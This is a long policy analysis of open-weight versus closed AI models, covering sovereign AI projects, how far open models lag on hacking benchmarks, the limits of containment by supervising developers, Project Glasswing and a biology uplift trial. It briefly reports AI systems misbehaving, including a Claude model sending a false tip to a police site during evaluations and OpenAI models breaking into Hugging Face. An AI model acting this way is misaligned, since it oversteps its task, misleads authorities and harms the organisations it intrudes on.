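Some governments want a domestic developer even if its models are weaker than American or Chinese ones. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, to compete for public support that included computing power and data. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided that the model wasn't independent enough. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage published the weights of their entries.

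South Korea was narrowing its support to a few companies, and those companies were publishing their models. Its officials wanted to avoid dependence on foreign technology, and publishing the models helps other Korean companies use what the public paid for.

Japan has been looser about what counts as a national model. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received funding from the government's Geniac programme, was Japan's largest model when it came out in March. People who examined its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Another Geniac model and Singapore's flagship, Sea-Lion, use Qwen.

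Government-backed language models outside the United States and China are often built on existing open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the compilers of an index of government-backed AI projects outside those two countries, reports that the index covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Of the 40 model projects that disclose how they were made, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both, so 23 relied at least partly on someone else's published weights.

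France has its own developer, Mistral, which publishes some of its models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's technology on computers that France controls. An American supplier of closed models might offer a similar installation, but it would still have to obey American export orders.

### Why countries without a frontier developer value open weights

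For most countries, the June order to Anthropic showed the risk of depending on closed models. A government with no frontier developer of its own can't order one to keep a service running, and the government of the developer's country may order the developer to stop it. In India, the Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* says open weights break a dependency that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". Saif Khan, a former American official, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models after the order, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

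The argument is sound for a model that a country already has and can run on its own computers. But models go out of date quickly, and the country still needs someone to publish the next one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to that of the telecoms company Huawei. China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and benefits from the dependence that follows. Some Chinese scholars hope for something similar, and Cheung and Wang quote one who argues that countries receiving the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. This is a prediction, and users can change a downloaded model more easily than they can replace a telephone network. It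 is most likely to come true where a country also buys Chinese cloud services and chips.

The October draft makes the problem of the next model more urgent. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what the draft means for countries that want AI of their own, and describes a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is allowing the models' release for now but showing that it could stop. A government that relies on Qwen could prepare by keeping copies, training its own engineers and checking that its software also works with an American or French model. Building a competitor would cost far more. The EU has a €200 billion AI investment plan, but The Decoder reports that its data centres are behind schedule.

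### Whether security agencies everywhere prefer few developers

Governments in these cases spend most of their time on the few strongest companies, but only some try to limit how many other developers there are or what they publish. The cases therefore don't show a general preference for few developers. China registered hundreds of services. The EU requires less of most open-source developers. South Korea picked a few teams for public support but kept the market open to others.

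Where the leading developers are based explains the differences better. American officials can give orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they lose some of that control when people move to open-weight models. Officials in India and Singapore lack that authority, so they gain control by holding the weights themselves. China had good reasons to publish weights while its models were far behind, and it proposed licences when they got close to the frontier. Britain fits this explanation less well, because it has no British-owned leading developer but still works mainly with closed companies. Its skilled testers may give it enough to offer in exchange for access.

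The comparison shows more about governments as a whole than about their security agencies. The Chinese draft came from the commerce and science ministries, Britain's institute is part of a science department, and the EU's AI Office is a civilian regulator. Intelligence services seldom publish their views on how many AI companies there should be.

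## Can supervising a few developers contain a dangerous capability?

To contain a dangerous ability, officials would have to permanently prevent anyone outside an approved group from developing or stealing it. Delay is a lesser aim, since the ability only has to stay scarce until people have repaired the systems it could attack. OpenAI's "defenders window" requires only delay, and American security agencies seem to expect no more than that. In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director predicted that criminals and hostile states would also get the abilities of the latest models, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

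If permanent containment is unlikely, the case for supervising a few developers depends on how much time it gains.

### How Britain measured the gap in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate of four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suited someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest suited people with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the two releases 4.3 months apart.

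The other test was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The range of four to seven months therefore describes one open-weight model on two kinds of work. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI also tested, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

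The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI found in 2025. Its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Price could also narrow the gap in practice. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

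A more basic limit on any such estimate is that testers can measure the lag only for abilities that an open-weight model has already matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3

A better test of that question came on 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it consistently beat the other models tested. Independent results were mixed. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, puts K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on one broad index but only tenth on an index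 of practical work by AI agents.

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. Their tests included ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, ideally one that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The table gives results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

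| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. K3 completed the attack once, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. Four closed models had already managed this, but nobody could withdraw K3 once its weights were public. The simulated network had no defenders, however, so the result doesn't show whether K3 could attack a well-run bank.

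The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A criminal renting one of them would have to get past the safeguards first, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

K3 was weak at writing working attacks, but within about three months Moonshot had built a much stronger hacking model, K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. According to The Next Web, removing cyberattack material from training cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for K3.

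In late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates.

### Other ways to measure the lag

Estimates for general ability vary more than those for hacking. Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

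Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. A near tie therefore counts as catching up, which makes the lag look a little shorter.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may be training their models on the public questions or similar ones, which would be a reason to trust the longer figure, although the private benchmarks might simply measure harder skills. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability is closer to the private results.

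It is also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and promotes open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

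That forecast is fragile because a small change in either rate would move the date a long way. American limits on computing power could also have the opposite effect. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to its earlier report that Moonshot's release gap could grow from six months to a year or longer.

### The arithmetic of delay

The delay that supervision gains has three parts. The government tests a model alone for g days, trusted partners use it for p days, and open-weight developers match it L days after its public launch. The total is:

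D = g + p + L

Suppose the government gets a model on 1 January and keeps it for the 30 days in the executive order. If partners then have it for 60 days (an assumption, since the order sets no limit), the public gets it on 1 April. If an open-weight model of equal ability follows four to seven months later, it appears between August and November, seven to ten months after the government got the closed one.

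Only the government gets all of that time. Its partners get six to nine months, and a hospital or small software company outside the programme gets four to seven.

GPT-5.6 had a much shorter preview. Its first partners got it 13 days before the public, which added less than half a month to the lag that followed. If officials had also had the model for a full 30 days before that, the total would be about 5.4 to 8.4 months. The table leaves out that uncertain month and also shows the result with K3.1 Pro's much shorter lag in general ability.

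| Time before public launch | Lag of 64 days | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, as in the example | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months | 7.4 months |

Adding the parts together assumes that competitors start catching up on the day of the public launch. This is reasonable if they learn mainly by copying the new model's answers, because they can't easily query a model that only 20 companies have. But Moonshot also trains models on its own schedule. Suppose it were going to reach a certain ability on 1 August regardless of when an American company launched a model with that ability. If the American company launched on 1 January, the measured lag would be seven months. If it waited until 1 April, the measured lag would be four months, but the ability would still spread on 1 August.

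In that case the preview gives partners a head start but doesn't postpone anything. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, so seven to ten months is an optimistic estimate even if AISI's figure for the lag is right. Officials could also gain time by hearing about a model earlier. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally capable models in private for months before release. A warning at that stage would give officials longer to prepare without delaying release.

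Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw the model later that month. On 4 November, 148 days after the release, K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download, and it has a higher general score in Raschka's comparison. The export controls lasted 18 of those days. This is only a rough check on containment, because the score covers many kinds of work besides hacking and K3.1 Pro might still be weaker at whatever worried the officials. But the order clearly didn't keep that general level of ability limited to a few developers for long.

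### Finding developers by their computing power

Laws and proposed laws in the United States, Europe and China all use the number of operations used in training to decide which models need attention. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If a result first needs 10^26 operations, the number needed t years later is:

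C = 10^26 / 6^t

At this rate, the computation needed to train an equally capable model would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two, less than 3 percent of the original amount. After about 15 months, a developer could match a model that the FRONTIER Act would at first have just caught, while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The rate is an estimate across the whole field, and a developer benefits only if it knows the better methods.

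The American threshold may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under the bill if one of its models had used more, but a new company whose models all fell below the threshold would not have to report them, even if they advanced the frontier. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it is still useful for identifying likely leaders, though it is a poor measure of any single model's capabilities.

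If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the most heavily trained Chinese models, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, should match a model trained with 10^26 operations about 11 months earlier. But on Raschka's measure, K3 and K3.1 Pro were only two to three months behind at release. The closed models may have used less computing than outsiders assumed, as Kaplan says, or the Chinese companies may have better methods or may have copied some of the work. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

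Moonshot's latest model, K3.1 Pro, shows another weakness in counting operations. According to Maier, it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in later training, which includes much more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The large rise in its hacking score therefore seems to have come without training a new model from scratch. Other groups can start from K3's published weights and try something similar, and might never run a training job large enough to attract attention.

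They would still need powerful hardware. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best overall. More than five groups can work at this level, but not thousands.

Most of those groups are also easy to name. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that three days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba previewed a Qwen model that it called second only to Fable. American officials knew about both companies but lacked authority over them, and a better register of developers wouldn't have changed that.

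Officials can't focus on just one of the leading companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites Epoch AI's finding that the top position on its index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A testing agreement that left out even one serious competitor could soon leave out the strongest model.

### Leaks from the known developers

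A lead also shrinks when a supervised company loses control of its work. Distillation is the easiest way, because a competitor can train on a model's outputs without having its weights. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, but his accusation doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from them.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at writing attacks than American models. This is plausible because a developer training on a hosted model's outputs gets few examples of exploits if the model refuses to write them. If so, filters on closed models would slow the spread of the most dangerous skills even when they fail to stop other skills from being copied. But K3.1 Pro's progress a few months later suggests that Moonshot could develop those skills by training its own model further.

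AI companies have limited legal means to stop copying. @IT explains that developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than a copyright violation, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but recovering what the customer has already learned is much harder, particularly when that customer is in China and used someone else's name.

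Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief would get the whole model at once and the lag would fall to zero. But the weights are large enough that a slow connection would delay the thief. A closed model the size of K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and about two weeks at 10 megabits per second. A laboratory can therefore restrict the connections out of the machines that hold its weights and watch for long transfers. These measures offer little protection against an insider who can remove the storage devices.

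Anthropic had an intrusion in October 2026. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered its business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

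If Anthropic is right that the weights stayed safe, its separation of business systems from models worked. But internal messages can still be valuable to a competitor, because a good training idea may be short enough to fit in one. At the rate of algorithmic improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, stolen ideas could save a trailing competitor months.

A closed model can also do damage without leaving its developer's computers. OpenAI's models did so when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did so during its cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed in October that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

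Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. But a review that starts 30 days before release can come too late to prevent an accident during development. The dangerous-capability tests that governments ask for can also cause an accident if testers make a mistake with the internet connection. To prevent such accidents, officials would have to look at how companies use models internally. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments and the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators might allow this.

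### How much time is enough

Whether seven months is useful depends on what people have to repair. A browser maker can often fix a flaw within weeks, so even GPT-5.6's short preview may have helped a company that used it well. Replacing the encryption used across the internet takes years.

That slower problem became urgent in December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of encryption already in use. The agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the method and said nobody could yet use the findings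 in a practical attack.

This is probably the best example so far of what officials gain from knowing the leading developers. The developers warned officials before the models were public, and the government and eight large technology companies then urged everyone to upgrade. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #197* that discoveries like these could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead.

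But American and British officials aim to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, about four years away. A delay of ten months would cover only about a fifth of that time. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and upgrading encryption won't protect the copies they already have.

Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes putting the question to people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls and more action against distillation so that the country could slow down. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead would always be better. For security, officials could set a more useful target by working out how long each kind of repair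 takes. Their current tools might gain enough time to fix a browser, but fixing the encryption would require several more years.

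## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Delaying a model's release keeps it from attackers, but also from most of the people who defend computer systems. Whether the delay improves security depends on which group would gain more from having the model.

In the July open letter, Microsoft and the other signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Taken alone, this means only that defenders shouldn't have worse tools than attackers, not that defenders gain more when both sides get the same model. The signatories come closer to that stronger claim when they argue that open models let many teams find and repair flaws.

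Dario Amodei disputes the stronger claim, writing in Anthropic's reply that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". His example is biology. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The signatories were writing mainly about software, so both sides could be right.

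Amodei wants to settle the question with tests before release. These tests can show whether a model writes working attacks, but not whether hospitals will install patches in time.

### Why the answer may differ by field

A software company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer at almost no cost. It can also use a model to look for flaws in its code before selling it, which leaves fewer for an attacker with the same model to find. If everyone installed fixes promptly, wide access would probably favour defenders in the long run.

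Many people don't install software repairs in time. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a flawed program and 99 percent of them install the repair in time. The other 100 are still exposed, and an attacker with a cheap AI model can try all 10,000 to find them. Criminals who will take any victim can therefore do well even when most defenders install repairs promptly.

Attackers can also start using a new model sooner than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that organisational politics holds defenders back more than technology does, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a machine, but a hospital can't let one experiment on its live systems. Chismon expected attacks to grow while automated defence struggled to keep up. The evidence at that point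 was mixed. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Defenders have a harder job in biology than in cybersecurity because they have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to people one at a time. The attacker may also need to succeed only once, since a contagious virus could spread around the world from a single release, while a computer break-in usually harms one organisation and its customers.

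Defences against biological attacks come mainly from vaccine developers and public health laboratories. They are far fewer than the people who have to defend computers against cyberattacks, so a company can give a biology model to most of them without giving it to everyone. OpenAI restricted access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 because of concerns about biological misuse, as R&D World (2026) reports. Biologists who don't get access still go without a useful tool.

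### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is a large trial of restricted access in software. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had similar models.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

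In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that an earlier Claude model had found 22 in version 148.

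A powerful model can help a defender like Mozilla, which owns the code, employs people who can repair it and can send updates to its users. The comparison between the two versions is less conclusive because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Anthropic said it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but acknowledged that it was adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do. Some asked it to slow down.

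Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these findings. The figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Findings in open-source software | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
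|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in about two months, but only 15 repairs. But the ledger's total of 217 repairs understates what the whole project achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, since partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without recording the repairs in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. The ledger may also be out of date, because in September it listed 202 repairs while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421.

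Many of the findings were also less serious than they first looked. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent in them.

Another of Anthropic's figures supports wider access. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic was promoting a product and didn't report how serious the flaws were. Even so, the weaker model seems to have led to quicker repairs when its users could change the code themselves.

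### What was new about Mythos

Attackers need to be able to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the public evidence on both skills. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

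Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in model credits, so the partners may have found more flaws because they searched more. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models.

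The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos then reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Australia's signals intelligence agency said that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the Mythos discoveries, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. That evidence needs care, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a whole program for it.

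If ordinary models are already good at finding flaws, restricting a model like Mythos mainly withholds its skill at writing exploits. Attackers probably lose more from that than defenders do. But defenders also use exploits, to check that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos raises fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who are now the bottleneck.

### Who was left outside

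Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. Glasswing had about 200 partners by June, at most one in a thousand of that number. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Most defenders lack that access, so they can't use the time in the same way.

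A small water company is unlikely to qualify for a programme built around attacks that affect 100 million people. It may still benefit if its software supplier is a partner and it installs the supplier's fixes. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (techUK, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects well-funded organisations to gain most from AI, while those with old equipment and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets.

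Publishing a model's weights wouldn't do much for the water company directly. The largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips, and a company without security staff couldn't act on thousands of findings. It would more likely hire a security firm, and open weights could give that firm a cheaper model or one that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack. Hugging Face ran into such refusals from closed models in July.

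Open-source maintainers have the skills to fix flaws but not the time. Wide access could add to their workload because more people would send them reports, many about the same flaws. VulnCheck describes one Anthropic tool that leaves maintainers to check whether its findings are real, and curl's team decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source security project to help maintainers sort reports. Paying more people to write fixes would probably help maintainers more than access to another model.

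Developers can also choose an option between a short list of partners and general release. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards once Anthropic has checked that their work is legitimate. A programme like this could reach many more defenders than Glasswing, although a small foreign company might find it hard to prove its identity.

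### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in attacks that Chismon expected came soon afterwards. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents to probe a network, try to break in and learn from each failure. The NCSC said the attackers ran it cheaply with "capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models without permission.

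This supports the concern about open weights, but the NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access to closed ones. If most used resellers, stricter customer checks for closed models would help more than limits on publishing weights.

The scale is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found such software on 8,105 computers. People first wrote these programs to test their own defences, so some of those computers may belong to legitimate testers.

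According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. They mostly took advantage of leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and similar mistakes. Their software was also easy to detect because it made so many attempts.

These attacks therefore don't show that defenders need the most powerful models. An organisation can replace a leaked password without AI. Restricting Mythos wouldn't have prevented the attacks either, since much weaker models were good enough. Cheap models made it easier to look for careless organisations, which helps attackers until those organisations fix basic security problems.

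A cyberattack in late November disrupted services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government hasn't identified them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Until it does, the case isn't evidence about open or closed models in particular.

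Attackers misuse closed models as well. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in each of its operations, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions. In another case, criminals with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They sold it for $400 to $1,200, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company GitLab.

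The public knows about these cases because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing, and it disrupted the Chinese campaign. Nobody can see as much of what people do with models they run on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, warns that skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason. Counting known cases would therefore make closed models look more dangerous than they are.

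The NCSC's finding about old weaknesses may not hold for much longer. In tests that AISI reported by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The testers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find one. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the result doesn't show whether a model could get past a capable security team. If open-weight models reach this level in a few months, replacing leaked passwords will no longer be enough.

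### The evidence on biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on biology, a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their biological safety filters off.

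Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

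With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

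The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A better model could get those answers right, but practical skill may be harder to get from a chatbot. This is a reason to expect biology to change more slowly than hacking.

The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the far stronger models of December 2026, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from expert advice. A real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, but probably wouldn't have a well-equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock.

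Officials are still worried. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said on 5 December that it was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). She gave no details of any case, so her warning shows what MI6 is watching for but can't replace a trial with current models.

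### Safeguards built into open models

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on filters that run on their own computers, so some try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model from the start. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that cancelled only about a sixth of the rise in its hacking score since K3. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at hacking, even when attack material is removed from its training.

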